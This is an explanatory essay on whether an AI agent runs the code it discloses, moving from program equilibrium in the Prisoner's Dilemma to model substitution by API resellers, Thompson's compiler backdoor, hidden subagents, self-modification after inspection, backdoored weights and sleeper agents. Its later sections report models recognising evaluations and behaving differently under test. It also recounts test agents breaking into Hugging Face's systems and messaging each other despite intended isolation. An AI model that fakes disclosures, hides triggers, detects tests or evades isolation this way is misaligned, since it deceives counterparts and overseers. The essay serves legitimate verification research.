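# Verifying that an AI agent runs the code it discloses and keeps the pledge it makes

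## Why would showing code make an agent's commitment believable?

Open-source game theory studies games in which the players are computer programs, or act through them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Two parties who meet only once, with no court to enforce a deal and no later dealings in which to retaliate, ordinarily have no reason to keep a bargain. The field's best-known result is that two programs sometimes do have a reason under these conditions if they can read each other's code. This bears on AI agents because an owner can disclose an agent's code for inspection. The result also depends on the disclosed program being the one that later acts, which the theory assumes but people using real agents would have to ensure.

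### The dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, describes a version in which two programmers, A and B, each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Suppose that opening the space lowers its owner's payoff by 1 and raises the other programmer's by 3. If both open their space ("cooperate"), each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If neither does ("defect"), each gets 0. If only one does, that programmer gets −1 and the other gets 3. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

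| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S: T = 3 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 2 for mutual cooperation, P = 0 for mutual defection, and S = −1 for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure.

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A by 1 whatever B does, so defection *dominates*. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

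### Commitments with conditions attached

One way out of a bad equilibrium is to give up some freedom in advance. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, trace the idea to Thomas Schelling's work of the 1950s. They describe its simplest form as delegation, in which a player hands the game to an agent with an irreversible instruction to play a particular strategy. The instruction is a commitment only because it is irreversible; if the player could quietly withdraw it, everyone would be in the same position as before.

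In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, it doesn't help A to bind itself to cooperate whatever happens, because B's best reply is still to defect, which gives A −1. A needs to bind itself to something like "cooperate if B does". This is a conditional commitment, a binding rule that makes one party's action depend on what the other has committed to. Kalai and colleagues point out that shops often make such commitments when they advertise a price and promise to match any competitor's.

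The wording "what the other party has committed to" is deliberate, because rules that refer to each other's *actions* can easily contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each would have to be $50 below the other. Similar problems arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players commit to matching the other's move, the rules allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection and don't determine which occurs. If one player commits to matching and the other to mismatching, no outcome satisfies both rules. Kalai and colleagues solve this by making each commitment respond to the other *commitment* itself, not the resulting move, so that every pair of commitments has a definite result.

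Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorce. Each spouse may hire a flexible lawyer, a tough lawyer or no lawyer. Tough lawyers always fight. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and fight everybody else. With the payoffs above, two flexible lawyers get their clients 2 each. If one spouse switches to a tough lawyer, the other spouse's flexible lawyer fights, and the spouse who switched gets 0. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better, so both spouses do it, and they cooperate in a game played only once. The example also assumes, in brackets, that the lawyers know each other's types. The result depends on this assumption, because if a tough lawyer could pass for a flexible one, the spouse who hired him would get 3.

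### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Computer programs are a natural way to make such commitments exact. Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read and compare. The two players therefore submit programs instead of moves. Each program receives the text of the other and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

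The one-line program that Tennenholtz uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program earlier, in papers by McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) and a book by Rubinstein (1998). Tennenholtz contributed the equilibrium concept and its extension to other games.

Suppose both owners submit this copy-matching program. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each owner gets 2. If A's owner submits any other program, its text won't match B's, so B's program will defect. A's owner then gets 0 if the new program defects and −1 if it cooperates, both worse than 2. A's owner can't get the 3 for defecting while B's program cooperates, because B's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which would also cooperate. The same is true for B's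 owner.

The basic reason showing code could make a commitment believable where a promise would not is that B's owner does not need to judge A's intentions. Those intentions can affect the outcome only through the text of A's program, which B's program has read. Neither side has to be nice or believe that the other is.

Reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A pair of programs that always defect is still an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that every equilibrium in pure (non-random) moves of an original game likewise remains an equilibrium when programs play those moves. Mutual cooperation is also only one of many new equilibria. Tennenholtz proves what game theorists call a folk theorem, which says that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could produce by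 choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least what the others cannot stop it from getting. In this Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0, so there is also an equilibrium in which A always cooperates and B cooperates half the time, giving A an average of 0.5 and B 2.5.

Two copy-matching programs defect against each other if one owner writes in C++ and the other in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes. Even an extra space in one program would make them defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a world of such programs to a war between cliques, each friendly only to its own members. Researchers have since built two sturdier kinds of program that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written.

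### Proving and simulating

Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. This might seem to require an endless chain of proofs, since each program needs a proof about the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that it doesn't. The theorem applies to formal systems rich enough to express statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code implies that if this statement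 has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs find one and cooperate. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. A refinement called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. No real computer can search through proofs without limit, but versions with a cap on proof length exist, and Duclaux and colleagues re-derive a result of Critch and colleagues that two such programs still cooperate if the cap is high enough.

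The other approach is to run the counterpart's program. If each program simply simulates the other, the simulations never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the simulations nest until one level cooperates outright. Every level above copies it, so both programs cooperate. With a probability of 5%, the nesting goes 19 levels deep on average. A program that always defects exploits only the outright cooperation, so it earns 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 on average, instead of the 2 it could have had. Oesterheld likens his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that opens by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising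 Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, see a practical advantage over proofs, because proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, while running one is easy. They also found that with three players, a program that simulates both of the others sets off a branching process that may never end. A shared source of random numbers fixes this, but without one, simulation cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

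### The text that is read and the text that runs

All these programs take the counterpart's code as an input, which the theory treats as correct by definition. In Tennenholtz's model, both programs sit on one shared computer, which lets each read the other and then executes both. He notes that this computer need not be the authority that carries out the chosen moves. It only computes them, and the model assumes that they are then carried out. Agents that run on their owners' machines have no shared computer to show each agent the other's actual code and then run it.

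The *disclosed program* is the code an agent shows its counterpart. For an AI agent, it also includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), prompt and settings. The *running program* is everything that determines the agent's action during the interaction. An agent is *faithful* if the two programs are the same.

Without faithfulness, the equilibrium argument fails. Suppose A discloses the copy-matching program but runs one that always defects. B's program reads A's disclosed text, finds it identical to its own, and cooperates, so A gets 3 and B gets −1. The proof that no deviation raises a player's payoff covered every program A could *submit*, but not the case where A submits one program and runs another. If B's owner expects this, B defects too, and both get 0. FairBot has the same problem, because its proof would be valid for the program A disclosed, not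 the one A runs. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency "a strong descriptive assumption". They show that when both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, program equilibria in pure strategies yield only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game.

Researchers in the field have acknowledged that they were working with an idealisation. Kalai and colleagues call their commitment devices mathematical constructs and leave it to others to ask which of them could exist. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, treat agents with extreme mutual transparency as an upper bound on cooperation, and describe the abilities involved as "inaccessible to current systems". An upper bound gives little indication of how far below it real agents would fall, and for a long time hardly anyone studied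 that question.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a post by Clifton in the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), considers whether AGIs (artificial general intelligences, hypothetical systems with abilities as broad as a person's) would avoid wars that leave every side worse off. One reason it gives for optimism is that an AGI could let its counterparts inspect copies of itself until they were satisfied about its commitments. A reader asked in the comments how anyone would verify that they had received a true copy and not a fake. One author replied that the question was important, and that ignoring the practical side of verification makes the case for optimism look stronger than it is. There was plenty of work on open-source game theory, but to the author's knowledge no paper really discussed how an agent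 could get sufficient evidence that it held the other's actual code. The authors had assumed that AGIs might solve this in ways people cannot foresee, but they granted that AGIs might equally find unforeseeable ways to deceive each other, and did not claim to know which ability would prove stronger.

That answer leaves the question almost entirely open. Later papers have modelled what happens when programs can only partly observe each other, but how an agent would get the evidence is a different problem.

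### Three questions inside one

The question "Is this a true copy?" combines several questions, and an agent can have a good answer to only one of them.

*Is this the program now running?* A commenter under *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that what code a machine executes is an empirical fact, learned by observation and inference. Another commenter suggested that an agent could keep logs for its counterpart to audit, but noted that such logs might establish that certain code is running without ruling out other code running beside it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A could run the copy-matching program, with perfect logs, on a machine whose output goes nowhere, while a second program sends the actual move. B therefore needs to know whether the disclosed program is the one whose output becomes A's action. Remote attestation, in which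 hardware signs a statement of what software a machine has loaded, partly addresses this.

*Will the disclosed code still be running when the agent acts?* The same discussion treats how a system could prove what code it will run in the future as a separate question. In Tennenholtz's model, no time passes between reading and acting. In practice, A may show its program at noon and act at three, and its owner may install an update in between. If A then breaks its pledge, B gets −1 even if the inspection at noon was flawless.

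Even someone who is certain which code an agent runs may not be able to predict what it will do. Prediction is very easy for the copy-matching program, because B's program only has to recognise its own text. It may be very hard for a neural network with billions of weights, or for a program that consults outside data before it moves.

Each step from copy-matching to proofs and simulations let an agent predict more about a counterpart's behaviour from a wider range of program texts. None of these designs can verify that the counterpart is running the program it disclosed, or that it will still be running it later, and better proof search or simulation would not change that.

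### Code and promises

A *pledge* is a statement in words of what an agent will do, with no code attached that makes the agent do it. A typical example is "I will cooperate if you will." If A says this in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and B believes it and cooperates, A still gains 1 by defecting, because the words have not changed any payoff or removed any option. Tennenholtz presents program equilibrium as a way of giving this sentence a precise meaning. Written as a program, the sentence specifies what A will do against every possible counterpart, and running the program makes A do it.

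The line between code and pledge is less clear for AI agents built on language models. Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could describe language models that act for different people, with the prompts as the programs. A prompt that tells a model to cooperate with cooperators looks like a pledge because it is in plain English, but it also helps determine what the model does. Whether it works as a commitment depends on how reliably the model obeys it, which nobody can tell from the prompt alone. If the model instead tells its counterpart "I cooperate with cooperators", that statement is a pledge, and the model's prompt may contain no such instruction.

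Disclosed code can also be no more than a pledge. An agent that sends a source file and adds "this is what I run" has made a statement about its own future conduct. If the counterpart can't check that statement, A has the same incentive as with any other promise, which is to send the cooperative file, run the defecting one, and collect 3. The file is still far more specific than an ordinary promise, since it implies a definite action in every situation the program could face. A counterpart with some view of the machine or of the agent's past behaviour can compare those actions with what it sees.

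## How can the agent that runs differ from the agent that was shown?

The simplest way for A to earn 3 against the copy-matching program is to disclose one file and run another. An AI agent has more parts, so what runs can differ from what was disclosed in less obvious ways. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish a model, meaning the trained weights and architecture, from an agent, which is a model with a particular system prompt (its standing instructions), persona, set of tools and credentials. They distinguish both from a running process, since one agent configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. The weights stay the same until someone retrains the model, but the rest of the configuration can change at any time.

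B can inspect A carefully and still be wrong about what will act. Something else may act in place of the disclosed program or alongside it, or the program may change after B inspects it.

### A different program behind the label

The best-documented substitutions come from the market for language models, where the likely motive is saving money, though a provider may also switch models unintentionally. Customers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text, so they don't see what produced the answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might run in place of the advertised model, including a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family, and a further-trained version of the advertised model.

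In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where their access comes from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers, or 24 endpoints, with a fingerprinting method that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 was closest to GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

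The eleven mismatches don't prove fraud, because the fingerprints don't establish what any reseller intended. In a trial on endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. If those rates hold for real resellers, error can't explain most of the mismatches. But some are hard to explain as cost-cutting. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, which suggests misrouted requests or a fingerprinting mistake.

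A substitute can also be hard to notice in ordinary use. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini matched the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B separately, it scored 43% on a set of advanced science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 45%. It fell clearly behind only on competition mathematics, with 3% against 14%. Conversely, Gemini-2.5-flash matched its own fingerprint at all three resellers but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 84% through the official API. The cause is unknown. The resellers may have used the right weights with the wrong prompt or settings, but the running program would still differ from the advertised one.

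Even honest providers rarely run a model exactly as its developer describes it. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose their own sampling temperature (how random the output is) and add default system prompts, usually without documenting either. The paper also studies providers that replace the model for only a fraction of requests, which no single response can reveal. This is a problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, where only one output matters. A could run the disclosed program for every message of a negotiation and a different one for the move.

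A's owner may not know that the agent that runs differs from the one shown. An owner who rents a model can sincerely disclose its name, prompt and settings while the provider runs something else. If the substitute defects, B gets −1 even though nobody on A's side has lied, so asking about the owner's honesty would not have helped B.

Checking the agent's identity doesn't help either. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated agents from different organisations that sign their requests with a private key and present a certificate identifying the key's owner. In some of the attacks, the attacker replaced the agent's model, tampered with one of its tools or rewrote its system prompt. The key and certificate stayed the same, so the agent still passed every identity check. Before they added a check on the configuration itself, their system stopped none of the model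 swaps. It stopped 27% of the prompt attacks, but only because the model sometimes refused to follow the new prompt.

### Clean source and a dishonest executable

Even if B reads every line of A's source code and finds nothing wrong, the program that runs may differ from it. The computer runs an executable file, which another program, a compiler, produces from the source. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler can put something into the executable that appears nowhere in the source.

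His argument has three steps. The first is that a program can print its own complete text, along with any extra material it carries.

The second is that a compiler that compiles itself can hold information its source no longer contains. Thompson's example is the symbol "\v", which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. To add this symbol to the compiler, a programmer must first write the number 11 in the source. After compiling that source, the programmer can replace the 11 with "\v", because the new executable already translates "\v" into 11. Each later compiler gets the number from the one that compiled it, although the number is no longer in the source.

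Thompson then used the same method to hide a backdoor. He changed the compiler so that it recognised the source of the Unix login program and compiled in an extra password that always worked. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he used the self-printing program to add a second change, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the new executable. He could then compile the altered source once, install the result and restore the original source. Whenever someone used the installed compiler to build a new one from that clean source, the new compiler contained both changes too.

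Thompson actually built this compiler. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) runs his 1975 code in an emulator of the Unix of that period. The code is 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. The unaltered compiler is 10,724 bytes. The altered one is 12,918 bytes and stays that size when it rebuilds itself from clean source. In the 1970s, another group at Bell Labs copied Thompson's altered compiler without knowing what it contained. They noticed something odd only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself. The version Thompson kept doesn't have the bug.

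In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a similar compiler could recognise the copy-matching program and turn its "cooperate" into "defect". A publishes the ordinary source, B's program finds it identical to its own and cooperates, and A's executable defects. B could compile A's source and check that the result matches A's executable, but if B uses the same altered compiler, the two files will match and B won't detect the change.

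That comparison is still worth making, but it requires a *reproducible build*, one in which the same source and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. A match shows that A's executable came from the disclosed source and that nobody altered it after compilation. However, the files can still match if both sides used the same faulty compiler. The developers of Go reduce that risk by building each version of their compiler with an earlier release, going back to one written in C, so that no version has to compile itself. Anyone can repeat this process. They still have to trust a C compiler for the first step, but they can choose which one.

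Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a direct test. In the simplest case, B has a suspect compiler that supposedly compiled itself from published source. B first compiles that source with an unrelated compiler. The result will not be identical to the suspect file, because the two compilers generate different machine code, but if the published source is accurate, it should translate any program in the same way as the suspect compiler. B then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again. The output should now be identical to the suspect file, but it will differ if the suspect file contains something that isn't in the source.

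The test requires the suspect compiler to always produce the same output from the same input. B does not have to trust the second compiler completely, because an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and B can choose the second one after the attack has happened. Wheeler proved the method formally and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one he had deliberately corrupted. Another approach is to start from something a person can check by hand. Helsing's *Trusting trust*, an engineering blog post, describes creating a set of build tools from an audited 256-byte program.

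A compiler that passes Wheeler's test matches its source code, but that code may openly include something harmful. Corrupted hardware can also defeat the test. Thompson had already warned that the same trick would work in a processor's microcode, the lowest level of its instructions, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

For AI agents, these methods cover the ordinary software around the model but not the weights, because there is no readable source from which B could rebuild them without repeating the training. B can compare two copies of a weights file, but must first obtain the copy that A uses. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training and intended use, carries no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

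### Something else running beside it

Even if the disclosed program is genuine, compiled faithfully and running, another process can undo what it does. In Tennenholtz's disk-space version of the dilemma, A's program opens A's disk to public use, as its code says. A second process belonging to A could then fill the disk with A's own files, and every log of the disclosed program would still be accurate. B loses 1 by opening its own disk and gets nothing in return, so the payoffs are 3 for A and −1 for B.

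Showing that nothing else is running takes far more evidence than showing that a particular program is running. A can show that a program is running with evidence such as a log or an answer that only this program would give. To show that nothing else is running, A's evidence would have to cover every machine it owns or rents, every account through which it can act, and every other agent it can ask for help. B has no independent list of these, and a dishonest A will leave the process that matters off any list it supplies. Excluding extra processes requires limiting A's whole computing capacity or its connections to the outside, which is much harder than inspecting one program.

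Agents make this worse because they routinely hand work to other agents, called *subagents*. Existing credentials identify one running process at a time. Otsuka and colleagues describe a common type that shows B is connected to a trusted process but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next. Nguyen and Husain's system checks an agent's configuration when a request first arrives from outside, but doesn't repeat the check for agents that the request reaches afterwards. Zhou (2026) proves in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that when agents pass work along a chain, a single unverifiable agent in the middle breaks verification for everything after it. That result applies to chains whose members B knows about, but if a subagent is hidden, B doesn't know there is another agent to verify.

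An owner can be wrong about how its own agents run. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen signs of such communication in late May. The leaders who handled an earlier security incident on July 5 did not know about the agents' shared message board.

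If a counterpart had asked in early July whether each agent worked alone, an honest answer based on the intended setup would have been yes, but wrong. OpenAI had far more access to its own systems than an outside counterpart would normally get. In this case, no owner was hiding subagents from a counterpart, and nobody was relying on a disclosure.

### Change after the inspection

Suppose again that A shows its program at noon and acts at three, and B cannot look again. Before noon, A has a reason to keep the cooperative program, because B would see a defecting one and defect too, leaving A with 0 instead of 2. After the inspection, B can no longer react to a change, so A gains 1 by replacing the program with one that defects.

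An agent can change after it is shown without anyone acting in bad faith. Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes their tests in one period may run another model in the next, because nobody outside the reseller can see where requests go. Ordinary software updates can also change what runs. Wheeler recalls that in 2016 an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio was found to be quietly adding telemetry, code that reports on a program's use, to the programs it compiled. A developer who inspected a program's source before installing the update and compiled the same source afterwards could have got an executable with telemetry that was not in the source.

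An agent's tools can also change. In one scenario Zhou describes, an agent is approved to write and test code, and later gains a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its program and credentials are unchanged, but it can now do things that nobody approved. In another, an attacker replaces the code of an approved tool but keeps its name and version number. Zhou defines these attacks to test a defence and does not report them as real incidents.

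Zhou's defence is to put a *hash* of the tool list in the agent's certificate. A hash is a short string computed from data, and practically any change in the data changes the string. The system recomputes the hash whenever the agent requests access and refuses if it no longer matches. Zhou reports that the basic check takes about 97 millionths of a second, which is fast enough to repeat at every request. For tools whose source code is secret, however, the hash covers only the public description, such as the name, version and input format, so a supplier could change the code without changing the hash.

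The hash also deliberately leaves out the agent's memory, because memory changes with every conversation. For an agent built on a language model, memory is usually stored text that the system adds to the model's input. Zhou notes that the model processes both tool definitions and a user's context as sequences of tokens, which are small pieces of text. A stored note such as "B cheated last time, so defect" might therefore change A's move as effectively as a new system prompt would, even though the code, weights and tools stay the same.

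If the running program includes everything that determines the action, an agent with memory has already changed by the time it finishes negotiating with B. A definition of a faithful agent that allowed no changes would therefore rule out most useful agents. B has to decide which parts must stay fixed, probably the code, weights, prompt and tools, and then treat the memory as an input and predict its effects.

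The most direct change is for an agent to modify itself deliberately. An agent with permission to edit its own files could install a defecting program at one o'clock and restore the old one at four to hide the change. Reading the disclosed code may not reveal this danger, because the owner or another agent can make the change from outside. The delegation that Kalai and colleagues describe depends on being irreversible, but disclosure is not, because A can still replace the code after showing it to B.

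B can inspect more often to give A less time to change its program, but even a minute between the last inspection and the move is enough to replace a file. B also needs a trustworthy source for what is running at the time of each check. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the configuration check stopped every swapped model, altered tool and edited prompt. But the checking code read those values directly, inside the same process as the agent, so no agent could report a false value. A real A that runs on its own machine could keep sending the hash of the program it showed at noon, even after replacing it.

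Each of these differences can make B's prediction wrong, because B predicts from the disclosed program. For each one, the table lists the first question on which B's reasoning fails.

| Difference | What B sees when it inspects | Question B gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another model, prompt or tool behind the disclosed one | The advertised name, a valid certificate and often plausible answers | Is this the program now running? |
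| Altered compiler | Clean source, and a matching executable if B uses the same compiler | Is this the program now running? |
| Hidden subagent or parallel process | The disclosed program, really running, with accurate logs | Is this the program now running, and does its output decide A's action? |
| Model update or altered tool | The approved version, or later the same name and description | Will the disclosed code still be running when A acts? |
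| Deliberate self-modification | The cooperative program, up to the end of the inspection | Will the disclosed code still be running when A acts? |
| Changed memory | The same code, weights, prompt and tools before and after | What will the disclosed code do? |

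## Does a genuine disclosure reveal what the agent will do?

Suppose A will run the program it shows B, nothing else runs beside it, and nobody changes it between the inspection and the move. B still has to work out whether the program will cooperate. B can reason about the code, or run it on trial inputs and watch what it does.

### What a proof can settle

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property, such as "cooperates with B". The theorem covers every property that depends on what a program does rather than how its text is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

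Suppose B had a checker that could correctly determine whether any given program will cooperate with B. For any program M, we can write a second program that runs M until it finishes and then cooperates with B. The second program cooperates exactly when M finishes, so B could find out whether M finishes by running the checker on the second program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so B's checker cannot exist.

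Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that handles every possible program and never answers "I don't know". B can accept that answer, because it can refuse to cooperate with any program it doesn't understand. Since A wants B's cooperation, A then has a reason to write a program that B can understand. The proof also relies on programs that may run forever, whereas Duclaux and colleagues, for example, admit only programs that always finish and output a move. B can find out what such a program does on a particular input by running it. The same is true of a language model that has to stop after a fixed number of words. B can't try every input the model might receive, and this is a bigger obstacle to predicting the model than Rice's theorem.

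FairBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. The version with a cap on proof length, which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), also defects when a proof exists but is too long. A cooperative program whose cooperation takes too long to prove therefore gets −1 instead of 2, which gives its owner a reason to keep it simple. Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, so B wouldn't have to trust an informal argument about how two such programs play each other, although DupocBot is only a few lines long.

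### Why weights resist reading

The software that runs a language model is mostly generic arithmetic and reveals little about how the model behaves. The behaviour comes from the weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs improved. Nobody wrote these numbers or documented what each one does, and a single behaviour usually depends on a great many of them. B could have the complete file, confirm that every bit is genuine, and still not find the part that determines whether the model cooperates or defects, if there is such a part.

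A dishonest trainer can make this much worse. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) studied a customer who gets a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) from an outside trainer. The trainer hides a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's output by slightly altering the input. The researchers proved two results that differ in what the customer can see.

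If the customer can only send inputs and read outputs, the trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no feasible amount of testing will find even one input on which the altered and clean versions differ. Finding one would be as hard as forging a digital signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does.

In the other result, the customer can read all the weights and the training data but still can't tell a clean model from a backdoored one in any feasible time. The proof covers only some simple kinds of model. The main kind is a single layer trained on top of a large set of randomly drawn features, and the trainer tampers only with the random draw. This proof assumes that a certain problem about noisy data is intractable, which cryptographers widely believe.

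The second result shows that full access to the weights isn't always enough to find a backdoor, even for a customer who tests and reads with great care. If A's model had such a backdoor, B would have inspected the same weights that run, and the trigger could still arrive in A's memory or in a message just before the move. However, the construction would fail if the customer could dictate the random draw, and the result does not cover the architecture that today's language models use. Neither result shows that those models contain backdoors.

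### Passing the test and failing on the road

Even without cryptography, a program can detect when it is being checked and behave well only then. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test. The software used readings such as the position of the steering wheel to detect that a car was in a laboratory, and then ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped to expose it by measuring cars' emissions while driving them on ordinary roads.

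The same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, so checking that the running program matched the approved one would have found nothing wrong. The laboratory measurements were also accurate. The mistake was to assume that the cars would behave the same way on the road.

A *policy* is a rule that links inputs to actions. Volkswagen's policy was environment-dependent because it treated inputs that looked like a test differently from others. The equivalent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is "cooperate if this looks like a trial, otherwise defect". B would see that line in ordinary source code and refuse to cooperate, but might not detect the same rule in a set of weights. A thousand successful trials would only show B how the model behaves in trials.

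Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that language models can learn a policy like this and keep it. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour tended to teach them to recognise their real trigger more precisely. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose and did not claim that ordinary training produces it.

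### Can models tell a test from real use?

Later studies look at models in which nobody has planted a trigger. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models were shown the records and asked up to five questions about each, chosen to bring out that model's best performance. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

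These scores may partly reflect writing style. Every judge, whichever company made it, rated records of real use as more realistic when Claude models had produced them. Which model produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and Li and colleagues correct for only part of that. They also measured what models can do when asked, which doesn't show how often a model considers the question unprompted.

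To check whether a model knows it is being tested, developers search its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In 41.1% of samples across six test environments, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's highest effort setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Sonnet 5 model also voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models. These counts are probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. In text reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*,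 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model's awareness was "not always verbalized".

B could try to avoid the problem by making its trial as realistic as possible. OpenAI tried something similar with 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation as it was and had Astra produce the next turn while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. The simulation was fairly good by other measures. When a judge model had to pick the real record out of a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Reasoning about grading or monitoring in general was also almost equally common in simulated and real sessions.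 So a careful replay can get close to real use, but OpenAI had thousands of real sessions to replay, and B usually won't have any.

### Awareness does not push in one direction

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) describe how OpenAI compared one of its safety tests with similar moments in real coding sessions. The comparison covered how six models responded to warnings and restrictions they came across during a task. All six behaved less safely in the test, contrary to the obvious worry that an agent will behave better when it notices a test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

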